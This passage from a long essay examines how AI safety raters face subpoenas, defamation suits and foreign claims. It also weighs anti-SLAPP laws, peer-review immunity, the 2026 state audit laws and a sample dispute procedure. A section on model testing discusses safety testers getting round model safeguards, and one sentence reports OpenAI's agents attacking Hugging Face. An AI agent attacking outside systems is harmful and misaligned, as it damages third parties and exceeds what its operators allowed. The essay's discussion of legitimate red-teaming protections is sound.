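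OpenAI explained the subpoenas by saying that competitors might be funding its critics. Kwon pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and he said the other groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers commonly start with broad wording, then negotiate it down. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the main aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Some of OpenAI's suspicions had little evidence behind them. It suspected a link between CANI and Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said the company's name came from the street's old name.

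The explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk. It had some basis in FLI's case, since Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and his company xAI is one of the developers FLI grades. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed every document Encode had about a state bill. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, said that Encode's brief had already disclosed its funding, and that Ekō, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the tactic publicly while still working there.

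The court limited OpenAI's search for evidence, though apparently without ruling on what critics have to disclose. A magistrate judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy it, but reconsidered in August 2025 after seeing how much material OpenAI was seeking. The judge then temporarily blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's possible role, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and refused to hand over private communications. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says OpenAI never replied.

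OpenAI won the case in May 2026 because a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Banker's *OpenAI спечели делото срещу Илон Мъск* (2026). Whether he sued in time had nothing to do with who funds OpenAI's critics.

### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he didn't have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. The more lasting damage for him was to his insurance.

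After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy insurance for legal costs. He told Field that every insurer turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he said. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that the refusals came after news coverage of the dispute, so the publicity may have mattered more to insurers than the strength of anyone's legal case.

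Media liability insurance typically pays for a publisher's lawyers as well as for damages, up to a limit. Without it, a small rater that gets a threatening letter may have to delete a criticism it could have defended. Johnston's is only one account, though. Insurers are often reluctant to cover somebody already in a dispute, so it makes sense for a rater to buy insurance before publishing its first grade. Even then, the premium can rise after a claim, and a long case can use up the limit.

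### X's lawsuits against two watchdogs

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticise X, his social network. X sued two of them in 2023. Both investigate how platforms behave and publicise their findings, which advertisers pay attention to, though neither gives letter grades.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had reported that X left up most of the hateful posts the group flagged. X sued, claiming that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by using software to collect posts, and had used someone else's login to get data from a social-media analytics firm. X did not claim defamation, but it sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it lost after the reports. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit, writing that it was "about punishing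 the Defendants for their speech". He thought X was trying to recover for damage to its reputation without having to prove that anything CCDH wrote was false. X appealed the dismissal.

X's case against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, went differently. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of ads on X for companies such as IBM and Apple next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued for business disparagement and interference with its contracts. It didn't deny that the ads had appeared there, but alleged that Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and big brands, then kept refreshing the page until the pairings came up. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. He also ordered Media Matters to turn over information about its donors, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, put that order on hold.

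Like Suzuki in its suit against *Consumer Reports*, X alleges that the tester arranged the result. The allegation is serious if Media Matters led readers to think ordinary users would often see those pairings. But by July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees over its disputes with X and government officials, according to the *New York Times*, and it had cut staff. X's companies also sued it in Ireland and Singapore.

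### Investigations by public officials

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of Media Matters within days of the article and demanded internal records. Media Matters sued him. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the demand, which the court found was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

That same month the FTC issued its own demand, as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers and watchdogs had illegally organised boycotts. It sought, among other things, records from the X litigation and communications with other groups that monitor misinformation and hate speech. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025, again finding that it was probably retaliation. The FTC appealed. The agency's defenders can argue that a boycott agreement among competing advertisers may well break antitrust law, and that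 an investigator has to see the messages to find out. Sooknanan's order doesn't prevent the FTC from investigating such agreements in general.

NewsGuard is more like an AI rater. It scores news sites out of 100 on standards such as whether they correct their errors, and advertisers use the scores to decide where to place ads. The FTC also demanded NewsGuard's records in 2025. It then let the advertising company Omnicom buy a rival on the condition that Omnicom restrict its use of outside ratings of journalistic standards to choose where its clients' ads run. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions and scaring away its customers.

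The second tactic is especially hard for a rater to fight, because the order binds its customers. In a similar case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce third parties into punishing a group for its speech. A government that disliked FLI's grades therefore couldn't lawfully coerce FLI's insurer into dropping it, but FLI would have to prove that the coercion took place.

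### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought to burden a critic. The best-known law against such suits is California's, passed in 1992. FLI could invoke it if, for example, Mistral sued in a California state court for defamation over the F grade it received from FLI.

FLI would have 60 days to file an anti-SLAPP motion, and filing it would pause most discovery, the stage in which the two sides exchange evidence and spend much of their money. FLI would first have to show that Mistral's claim arose from speech on a public issue, which should be easy. Mistral would then have to show that its claim had at least minimal merit, meaning a sound legal theory and evidence that could support a verdict if a jury believed it. Mistral would most likely fail, because an F is probably opinion.

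If FLI won the motion, the judge would strike Mistral's claim and order Mistral to pay FLI's legal fees for the motion. This makes it easier for small raters to find a lawyer, because the lawyer can expect the other side to pay. If FLI lost, it could appeal before any trial, and it would have to pay Mistral's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

A plaintiff doesn't need to show much at the second step, and good claims usually survive it, as CalPERS showed in its suit against Moody's and S&P. The law also excludes some commercial statements, such as factual claims a company makes about a competitor's product while trying to make a sale. FLI could probably rely on the law, but an AI developer couldn't if it advertised its model by publishing false safety results about a rival's.

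### Where the protection runs out

About 40 states have an anti-SLAPP law, but the protection varies widely. Florida's law lets a defendant ask for a quick ruling and recover its fees if it wins, but it doesn't automatically pause discovery.

Federal courts are a bigger gap, since companies can often sue there when they and the rater are from different states. Congress has passed no federal anti-SLAPP law, and appeals courts disagree about whether state laws apply in federal cases. The Ninth Circuit applies much of California's, so Breyer could apply it to X's state-law claims. The Second, Fifth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits have refused to apply several state laws because federal rules already set out when a judge can end a case early. Texas has a strong anti-SLAPP law, but Media Matters couldn't use it in a federal court there. X therefore faced very different obstacles in the two courts,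 although it sued over similar reporting in the same year.

The protection has recently weakened in the Ninth Circuit too. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the court held that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately. In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't apply a Delaware rule requiring patients who sue doctors to file an expert's statement first. Companies will surely cite *Berk*, though it did not involve speech, to argue that federal courts shouldn't apply states' anti-SLAPP tests either.

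Anti-SLAPP laws generally don't help a rater subpoenaed in somebody else's lawsuit, because nobody has made a claim against it for a judge to strike. But under the federal rules, the rater can send a written objection, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to produce the documents unless a judge orders it to. It can also ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. A judge can suspend the deadline while considering the request, as a federal court explained in an *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026) about a different kind of government demand.

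The First Amendment may also help shield raters from subpoenas. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit protected a political campaign's internal messages because disclosure would have discouraged people from working together. Anyone who wants such messages has to show that they are highly relevant and not available elsewhere. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting that test for Encode's messages about SB 53.

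A rater needs a lawyer to use any of these defences, and usually can't recover the cost even if it wins. Judges can penalise a lawyer who sends a subpoena without taking reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly, but the recipient has to litigate that too. A simpler rule would require the sender of a broad subpoena to pay a small nonprofit's costs from the start. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay such costs.

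### Grades that readers see abroad

A rater that publishes online can face a lawsuit in any country where people read its grades. England was once notorious for such suits. In 2004 a Saudi businessman sued Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author, in London over her book about terrorist financing, which had sold 23 copies in England. She didn't defend the case, and she lost.

In the SPEECH Act of 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. If OpenAI won damages in London over the C grade FLI gave it, it would probably be unable to collect them from FLI in the United States. The Act wouldn't protect money FLI kept in Britain or cover its English legal fees.

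England has since made such suits harder. The Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm, which for a company means serious financial loss. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that the claimant must show the statement's actual or likely effect, not just that the words sound damaging. If the publisher lives outside the United Kingdom, the claimant must also show that England is clearly the best place to sue. But the loser in an English case normally pays much of the winner's costs, so a small rater takes a large risk by defending even a strong case. England's anti-SLAPP law, passed in 2023, covers only speech about economic crime.

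The European Union adopted a broader directive in April 2024, and member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element. If OpenAI sued SaferAI in Paris over its score, SaferAI could ask the judge to dismiss the claim early as manifestly unfounded, and OpenAI would have to show that it wasn't. The judge could also require OpenAI to deposit money towards SaferAI's costs.

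European courts must also refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if the case against the European speaker was manifestly unfounded or abusive. If OpenAI brought an abusive suit against SaferAI in California, SaferAI could claim compensation at home for its costs. But the directive doesn't cover criminal cases, and defamation is still a crime in France.

Foreign critics also face threats outside court. In December 2025 the State Department barred several Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, another group that rates news sites. Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

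### Raters who test the models

Testing a model exposes a rater to legal claims unrelated to what it publishes. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get round a model's safety controls, but a safety tester may need to do this. The developer can close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. It might also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

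The risk under the hacking law is smaller than it was. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to use a computer system doesn't break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who look for security flaws in good faith. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it's unclear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for, say, racial bias or bad medical advice.

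*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting dangerous flaws. Developers would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, and an independent body might decide who qualifies. Developers worry that someone who wants instructions for making a weapon could pose as a researcher. Checking researchers in advance would reduce that risk, but the developer shouldn't be the only one checking, because it could turn away its harshest critics.

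A promise not to sue over testing wouldn't protect false reports of the results, including those from a rigged comparison.

### The case for keeping lawsuits and subpoenas

A rater's private records are sometimes the only evidence of what went wrong with a rating. NetScout and the Florida hospitals obtained their raters' internal messages by suing, and both had good reason to ask for them, although NetScout lost its case. A law that ended every suit against a rater before discovery would also protect dishonest raters.

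California's law partly addresses this by letting a judge allow specific discovery for a good reason, even after the freeze begins. But a claimant who has to prove actual malice may still struggle, because the evidence of what the rater knew is usually in the rater's files. A small company that was wrongly given an F could lose at the second step, and owe the rater's legal fees, because it had no chance to obtain an email that would have supported its case.

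Large companies can use anti-SLAPP laws too. Moody's and S&P filed an anti-SLAPP motion against a public pension fund, and the appeals court didn't rule until 2014, almost five years after the fund sued them.

Subpoenas also have legitimate uses. Page, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics on this issue, accepted that the company was entitled to relevant evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. Anyone reading a safety grade would want to know whether a competitor had secretly paid the rater. If OpenAI had asked each group only about its dealings with Musk, the groups could have answered at little expense. Calvin and Johnston both said they would have had little objection to such a request.

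These arguments are strong against complete immunity but much weaker against making a company pay for a groundless suit or an excessive subpoena, since a company with good evidence could still sue. A rater can also publish its main funders and any payments from the companies it grades, which removes one of the better reasons for demanding its records. Publishing this might not have helped Encode, since its brief had already disclosed its funding.

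It's hard to tell how much legal pressure has changed AI safety ratings. FLI has published two more editions of its index since OpenAI subpoenaed it, and gave OpenAI a C in the latest. But FLI is much richer than the Midas Project, and nobody can count the criticisms that smaller groups decided not to publish.

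## The case for protection in return for fair procedure

A legislature could shield raters from lawsuits if they treat rated companies fairly. A rater that gathered the facts properly and heard the company's side would owe no damages, even if its grade was wrong. If it skipped those steps, it would have to defend itself under the ordinary law.

Under this conditional immunity, the company gets a hearing within weeks, while a correction is still useful, and the rater knows what it has to do to be protected. Judges can also tell whether a rater gave notice far more easily than whether a C was the right grade. The main worry is that a rater that has already decided on a grade could follow the procedure without seriously considering the company's objections and still be immune. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement for forty years, and doctors make the same complaint about it.

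### How hospital reviewers got their immunity

A hospital decides which doctors can treat patients there, and it relies on other doctors to judge whether a colleague is competent. These peer reviewers often compete with the colleague for patients. In the 1980s a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, sued doctors who had tried to push him out of the town's only hospital after he set up a rival practice, and a jury's verdict left them owing about $2 million. Congress feared that cases like this would scare doctors away from reviewing each other. In the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, it protected reviewers from damages on four conditions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Standards for professional review actions*. The reviewers must act:

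1. in the reasonable belief that they are furthering quality health care
2. after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts
3. after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts they found justify the action

A court presumes that the reviewers met all four conditions unless the doctor shows that they probably didn't.

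The Act describes one procedure that always satisfies the third condition. The hospital gives the doctor written reasons and at least 30 days to ask for a hearing, and nobody who decides the case can be in direct economic competition with the doctor. At the hearing the doctor can have a lawyer, question witnesses and present evidence, and the hospital must then give a written decision with reasons, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes. A hospital can skip this procedure when it restricts a doctor for up to 14 days during an investigation, and it can act at once if a patient may be in danger.

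Reviewers are immune only from damages, so a doctor can still ask a judge to restore his right to practise at the hospital. The immunity doesn't cover civil-rights claims. A doctor who brings a frivolous suit may have to pay the reviewers' legal fees.

### A $360 million verdict

The Fifth Circuit's *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008) shows how strong the protection is. Lawrence Poliner was a cardiologist with a solo practice at Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas. On 12 May 1998 he treated a man having a heart attack, and opened a partly blocked artery but missed another that was completely blocked. Hospital committees had already referred four of his other cases for review, though they had cleared him in one of them.

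The next day James Knochel, who chaired the internal medicine department, asked Poliner to stop working in the catheterisation lab during an investigation and told him the alternative was suspension. On the afternoon of 14 May Poliner received a letter to sign by five o'clock, and Knochel refused him time to consult a lawyer. Six cardiologists then reviewed 44 of his cases and found substandard care in more than half. The hospital suspended him from the lab in June. In November a hearing committee decided that the evidence available in June had justified the suspension, but it recommended restoring his privileges with a condition.

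Poliner sued, claiming that his practice threatened the hospital's dominant cardiology groups and that Knochel "had it in for" him. The trial judge held that the June suspension was immune, so the jury considered only the earlier restrictions, which had lasted less than 29 days. The jury never heard the six cardiologists' conclusions. Poliner proved about $10,000 in lost income, and the jury awarded him more than $360 million. The trial judge cut this to about $33 million, including interest.

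The Fifth Circuit overturned the award. It asked whether reasonable reviewers with the same information would have thought they were protecting patients, and it found that Knochel and the hospital met that test. They didn't have to be right, and their motives didn't matter, because "the good or bad faith of the reviewers is irrelevant". The court also declined to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws, since the Act sets its own standards.

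A similar law for AI raters would therefore be lenient toward a rater that broke its own published rules, as long as it still acted fairly. By contrast, Leapfrog lost under Florida's consumer-protection statute largely because its website misdescribed its method.

### Does the Act protect bad faith?

*Poliner* (2008), the law firm Foley & Lardner's advice to peer reviewers, says the Dallas jury believed that the hospital and its doctors had acted in bad faith. Law Journal Newsletters (2008) complained that the Act had "squelched many hopes for financial compensation for peer-review excesses". Critics call the worst cases sham peer review, in which a hospital uses a complaint about patient care to remove a competitor or a troublemaker.

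The argument for ignoring reviewers' motives is that almost any doctor under review can allege bad ones. In a small hospital, most people qualified to judge a cardiologist are his rivals, his partners or his friends. A rival can be right about a missed artery, and patients are safer if somebody acts on the criticism. If reviewers lost their immunity whenever a doctor plausibly accused them of spite, they would face the trials that Congress wanted to spare them.

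The four conditions exclude some abuses from immunity. In *Brown v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services* (1996), the Tenth Circuit held that a jury could deny a New Mexico hospital immunity because its review panel had looked at only two patient charts. In *Clark v. Columbia/HCA* (2001), Nevada's highest court denied immunity to a hospital that had removed a psychiatrist after he reported concerns to outside agencies. But a hostile reviewer who reads 44 charts and holds a proper hearing would probably keep immunity.

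That weakness should matter less for an AI rater that publishes its evidence. Hospitals mostly keep peer review confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the reviewers picked the worst charts. If FLI disliked OpenAI and chose its evidence unfairly, OpenAI could point to what FLI had left out.

Delay is a bigger problem. Poliner sued in May 2000, and Knochel didn't win until July 2008. A court has to examine the investigation in detail to decide whether reviewers made a reasonable effort, and that may require discovery that a small rater can't afford. Conditional immunity for raters would need an early ruling on whether the rater had met the conditions, with discovery limited to that question.

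American raters would also gain less from the bargain than hospital reviewers did. A large AI developer suing for defamation would probably have to prove actual malice, which is already harder than proving that a rater failed to make a reasonable effort. The immunity would be more useful against consumer-protection claims like the one Leapfrog faced, where a rater can lose without having been careless. Legislators can offer extra protection in return for fair procedure, but they can't take First Amendment protection away from raters who refuse to hold hearings.

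### Journals and accreditors

Britain offers scholars a limited form of this bargain. Section 6 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a scientific or academic matter in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one other expert independently reviewed its merit before publication. The section also protects a fair and accurate summary of the statement. Unlike the American hospital law, it does not protect an author who acts with malice.

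Few AI ratings would qualify for protection under section 6. FLI publishes its index on its own website, and its seven experts produce the grades rather than independently reviewing someone else's. A university team could qualify by publishing its scores in a peer-reviewed journal, but review often takes months, and the companies would have released newer models by then. Publishing only the method in a journal would let the team update its grades faster, but section 6 would then protect the method, not the later grades.

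American accreditors, the private bodies that certify schools and colleges, must treat schools fairly but get no immunity in return. A college that loses its accreditation usually loses access to federal student aid, and often closes. Because of this power, many courts require accreditors to follow fair rules, apply them without bias and have some evidence for their decisions. Federal law also requires an accreditor recognised by the Education Department to describe any deficiency in writing, let the school respond, and allow an appeal to a panel that excludes members of the body that made the decision.

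In return, judges defer to accreditors on the merits. In *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools and Colleges* (2015), the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had weighed the evidence about a Missouri massage school himself, awarded the school more than $400,000 and ordered the accreditor to restore its accreditation. The court held that he should have asked whether the accreditor's process was fair and its decision had support in the record, not whether he would have accredited the school.

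FLI has no comparable power, since OpenAI can sell its models whether it gets a C or an F. The argument for imposing a duty of fair procedure would be stronger if government buyers or insurers required a minimum grade. California's highest court reasoned similarly about doctors in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), holding that an insurer may owe a doctor a fair procedure before removing him from its list if removal would substantially impair his ability to practise.

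### What the new AI laws offer auditors

Three state laws passed in 2026 regulate auditors of AI developers. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, as CIO Dive reported. None of these laws offers auditors the protection that hospital reviewers get in return for fair procedure.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
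|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Makes auditors who check compliance with state law register from 2029 | Lets auditors seek a state designation, with criteria due by 2028 |
| Limits on pay | No payment can depend on the result | Reasonable pay is allowed | Market rates, and no payment can depend on the result |
| Developer's right to contest a finding | None in the audit provisions | None | None |
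| Immunity for the auditor | None in the audit provisions | None | None |

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI safety laws, and only Illinois requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can limit note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

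The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and explain the developer's reasons for it. The auditor will normally have to ask the developer for those reasons, which gives the developer an informal chance to correct mistakes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It could post a rebuttal beside them, but the same law forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its safety framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

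The audit is narrower than some summaries suggest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it checks compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text refers to the requirements of "this Section", which covers safety frameworks and public reports. The duty to have an anonymous channel for employees' concerns is apparently in a different section, so an Illinois auditor might never check a developer's whistleblowing channel, a subject FLI grades.

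AB 1405 gives California's auditors more duties. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must state the limits of each audit, including gaps in the evidence, and keep their documents for ten years. They can't audit their own work. Before removing an auditor from its register, the state must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem. An audited developer has no such right when it disagrees with a finding, although anyone, including the developer's employees, can report the auditor for misconduct.

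The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified. A later draft replaced this immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Both versions would have protected the company under review rather than the reviewer. They would also have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, much as sellers of mortgage securities looked for triple-A ratings.

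The legislature dropped both ideas. In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. No developer has to hire one of the designated auditors. If an injured user sues a developer that hired one, the audit will probably become evidence, and the auditor may have to answer a subpoena without special protection.

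None of these laws is meant to cover unpaid public raters. FLI grades companies for its own purposes, whereas both California laws define an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. But AB 1405's definition isn't limited to paid auditors. If a foundation asked the Midas Project to check whether OpenAI was following the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the Midas Project might have to register first, even if it did the work for free. It could reasonably object that the state was licensing speech about a public issue.

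President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't protect an auditor from lawsuits by investors or users, which would take legislation or a court ruling. The signatories could themselves promise not to sue raters, but the promise would give raters little protection unless it were a binding contract.

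Public raters may still benefit from the audits. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities regulation, because the law makes developers disclose information and leaves others to judge it. FLI now often has to trust that a developer has put its safety framework into practice, but from 2028 it could check this against a published audit report.

### A dispute from start to finish

A rater can adopt a fair procedure without waiting for a law. Suppose a rater grades nine companies, including a fictional developer called Calder, by FLI's method and adds a way to dispute the results.

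On 3 June, when the rater stops collecting evidence, it emails Calder all 37 entries about the company, with a source for each but no grades. Calder has five working days to reply and must attach evidence for any entry it disputes. Meanwhile, the reviewers start grading provisionally.

Calder answers on 9 June with three objections. The evidence sheet lists no public whistleblowing policy, but Calder says it posted one on 28 May. It also records no evidence that employees use any reporting channel, but Calder says they made 14 reports last year. Calder also thinks the index gives whistleblowing too much weight.

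A corrections editor who didn't compile the sheet has five working days to decide the factual points. She finds the policy on Calder's recruitment site, where the researchers hadn't looked. A company could backdate a web page, so she checks a public web archive. It saved a copy on 30 May, before the deadline, so she corrects the entry. She leaves the second entry unchanged because Calder, citing its employees' privacy, won't send any records of the 14 reports. She can't change the weight of a topic, but she passes the objection to the team planning the next edition and invites Calder to publish a reply.

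She then sends the policy to the five reviewers who grade governance and asks whether they want to change their grades, without suggesting what the grades should be.

| Reviewer | Provisional grade | Grade after reading the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | D (1.0) | C (2.0) |
| B | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) |
| C | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| D | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| E | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Average | 0.74, a D- | 1.34, a D+ |

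Reviewer C still gives a D because the policy doesn't protect contractors. The correction entitles Calder to a judgment based on the right facts, but not to a particular grade.

Suppose Calder's other five domain scores add up to 9.1. Its overall score changes as follows:

before: (9.1 + 0.74) / 6 = 1.64

after: (9.1 + 1.34) / 6 = 1.74

If the rater rounds down, as FLI appears to, counting the one web page it missed would raise Calder's grade from a D+ to a C-.

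Calder has five working days to appeal the decision on the 14 reports to an outside expert who has no ties to the rater or any company it grades. She can rule on facts and on whether the rater followed its procedure, but not on grades or weights. Calder lets her read its records in confidence, with the names removed, much as an Illinois developer can let an auditor read documents on its premises. The records show 14 reports but not what happened to the people who made them. She has the entry changed to reflect this, and the reviewers see the new wording before they finish, but none of them changes a grade.

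The expert has ten working days, until 7 July. If she needed longer, the rater would publish on time and mark the entry as under appeal. Otherwise any company could delay the whole index by appealing.

The rater publishes its corrections log with the index.

| Entry | Decision | Evidence | Decided by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | Changed from "none public" to "published 28 May" | Calder's link and an archived copy | Corrections editor, 16 June | Governance from D- to D+, overall from D+ to C- |
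| Use of the reporting channel | Changed from "no evidence" to "14 reports, outcomes not verified" | Records shown to an outside expert | Appeal expert, 7 July | None |
| Weight of whistleblowing | Unchanged, with a reply from Calder | None needed | Corrections editor, 16 June | None |

In a reply limited to 150 words and published beside its grade, Calder argues that readers learn more about a company's governance from its board and legal structure than from its whistleblowing rules. The makeup of the Future of Life Institute's summer index gives this objection some support. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and the company's record. If the six domains were weighted equally, as were the indicators within each, these three would make up an eighth of the overall score (3/4 × 1/6), the same share as seven and a half of the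 ten information-sharing indicators.

The rater answers that employees are often the first to know when a company ignores a danger. It can't tell readers what Calder would have scored with different weights, because its reviewers grade whole domains. It also shouldn't change the weights for Calder in the middle of an edition, since it would then have to regrade the other eight companies.

If Calder sued anyway, the log would be good evidence that the rater had no serious doubts about what it published. Under a law like the 1986 Act, the rater could also show that it had made a reasonable effort to find the facts and had given Calder notice and a hearing.

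### When a reviewer should step aside

Suppose reviewer E leads an advocacy group whose records Calder has subpoenaed. Sneha Revanur is in a similar position on FLI's panel because she leads Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed. FLI's summary of its method doesn't mention any rule on when a reviewer should step aside. Her grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether or how she graded OpenAI. Nothing suggests that she was unfair, and she may have been more generous than the other reviewers.

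OpenAI could still reasonably object that a person whose organisation has been fighting its lawyers may find it hard to judge the company fairly, and that readers may doubt the result even if she is fair. But if a subpoena were enough to remove a reviewer, companies could choose their own graders by subpoenaing their critics. For much the same reason, American judges don't normally have to step aside just because one of the parties has sued them.

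Existing rules on conflicts of interest are mostly about money. The 1986 Act keeps a doctor's direct competitors off the hearing panel, but it doesn't exclude people who dislike him. California's AB 1405 prevents an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit. It also bans any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. That could cover a bitter dispute, though its examples concern people who are too close to the company.

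A rater could have different rules for grading and for ruling on objections. Reviewer E should have no part in ruling on Calder's objections, because one person's decision can settle an objection. She should also stop grading Calder if she has a financial stake in the result or was in a legal dispute with the company before she joined the panel. If Calder started the dispute after she joined, she could keep grading, as long as the rater disclosed the dispute and checked whether her grade changed the result.

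Without E's D, Calder's governance average would be 1.43 instead of 1.34 and its overall score would be about 1.75 instead of 1.74, so both letter grades would stay the same. The rater should publish only that the letter grades would not change, because anyone who had the averages with and without E's grade could work out what she had given. If removing her grade did change a letter, the rater could ask a replacement to grade Calder.

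### What the procedure would cost

For a rater that works from documents, most of the cost is staff time. The estimate below assumes that nine companies each dispute ten entries, that each entry takes an hour and a half to check, and that five disputes go to appeal.

| Task, for one edition | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 90 disputed entries | 135 | $60 | $8,100 |
| Sending evidence sheets, publishing the log and replies | 36 | $60 | $2,160 |
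| Five appeals to an outside expert | 30 | $150 | $4,500 |
| Legal advice | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total | 211 | | $19,760 |

The reviewers would also spend a few unpaid hours each on regrading. Two editions a year would cost about $40,000, which FLI could easily afford but which is more than half of what the Midas Project took in during 2024. The cost would rise if companies tried to overwhelm a rater with objections. If all nine companies disputed all 37 of their entries, a single edition would cost nearly $42,000. Requiring evidence with each objection should prevent most of this, and the rater could also start with the objections that might change a grade.

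A very small rater could just send the sheet, allow a week for replies and keep a public log. That would take little more than one careful person. Two small raters could hear each other's appeals for free, provided neither had supplied the evidence in dispute.

Disputes over model tests cost far more, because someone may have to rerun the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits for free. A rater that can't afford to repeat an experiment could publish its prompts and results so that the company can do so, but the rater would then depend on the company to report its findings honestly.

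A public complaints system could cost even more. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that registering auditors and handling reports of misconduct under an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If few auditors register, the fees could be too high for an otherwise qualified nonprofit.

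## Where these views part, and what the evidence shows

Hearing companies' objections takes a rater time and money, which is worthwhile only if the ratings become more accurate. Supporters of a right of reply expect that they will, while opponents expect raters to give in to whoever complains hardest. People also disagree about whether liability makes raters careful or timid, and about whether OpenAI needs as much protection from mistakes as someone applying for a car loan. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on AI safety ratings, but researchers have studied how proxy advisers respond to complaints and how credit rating agencies respond to fees and new laws.

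### How often proxy advisers get facts wrong

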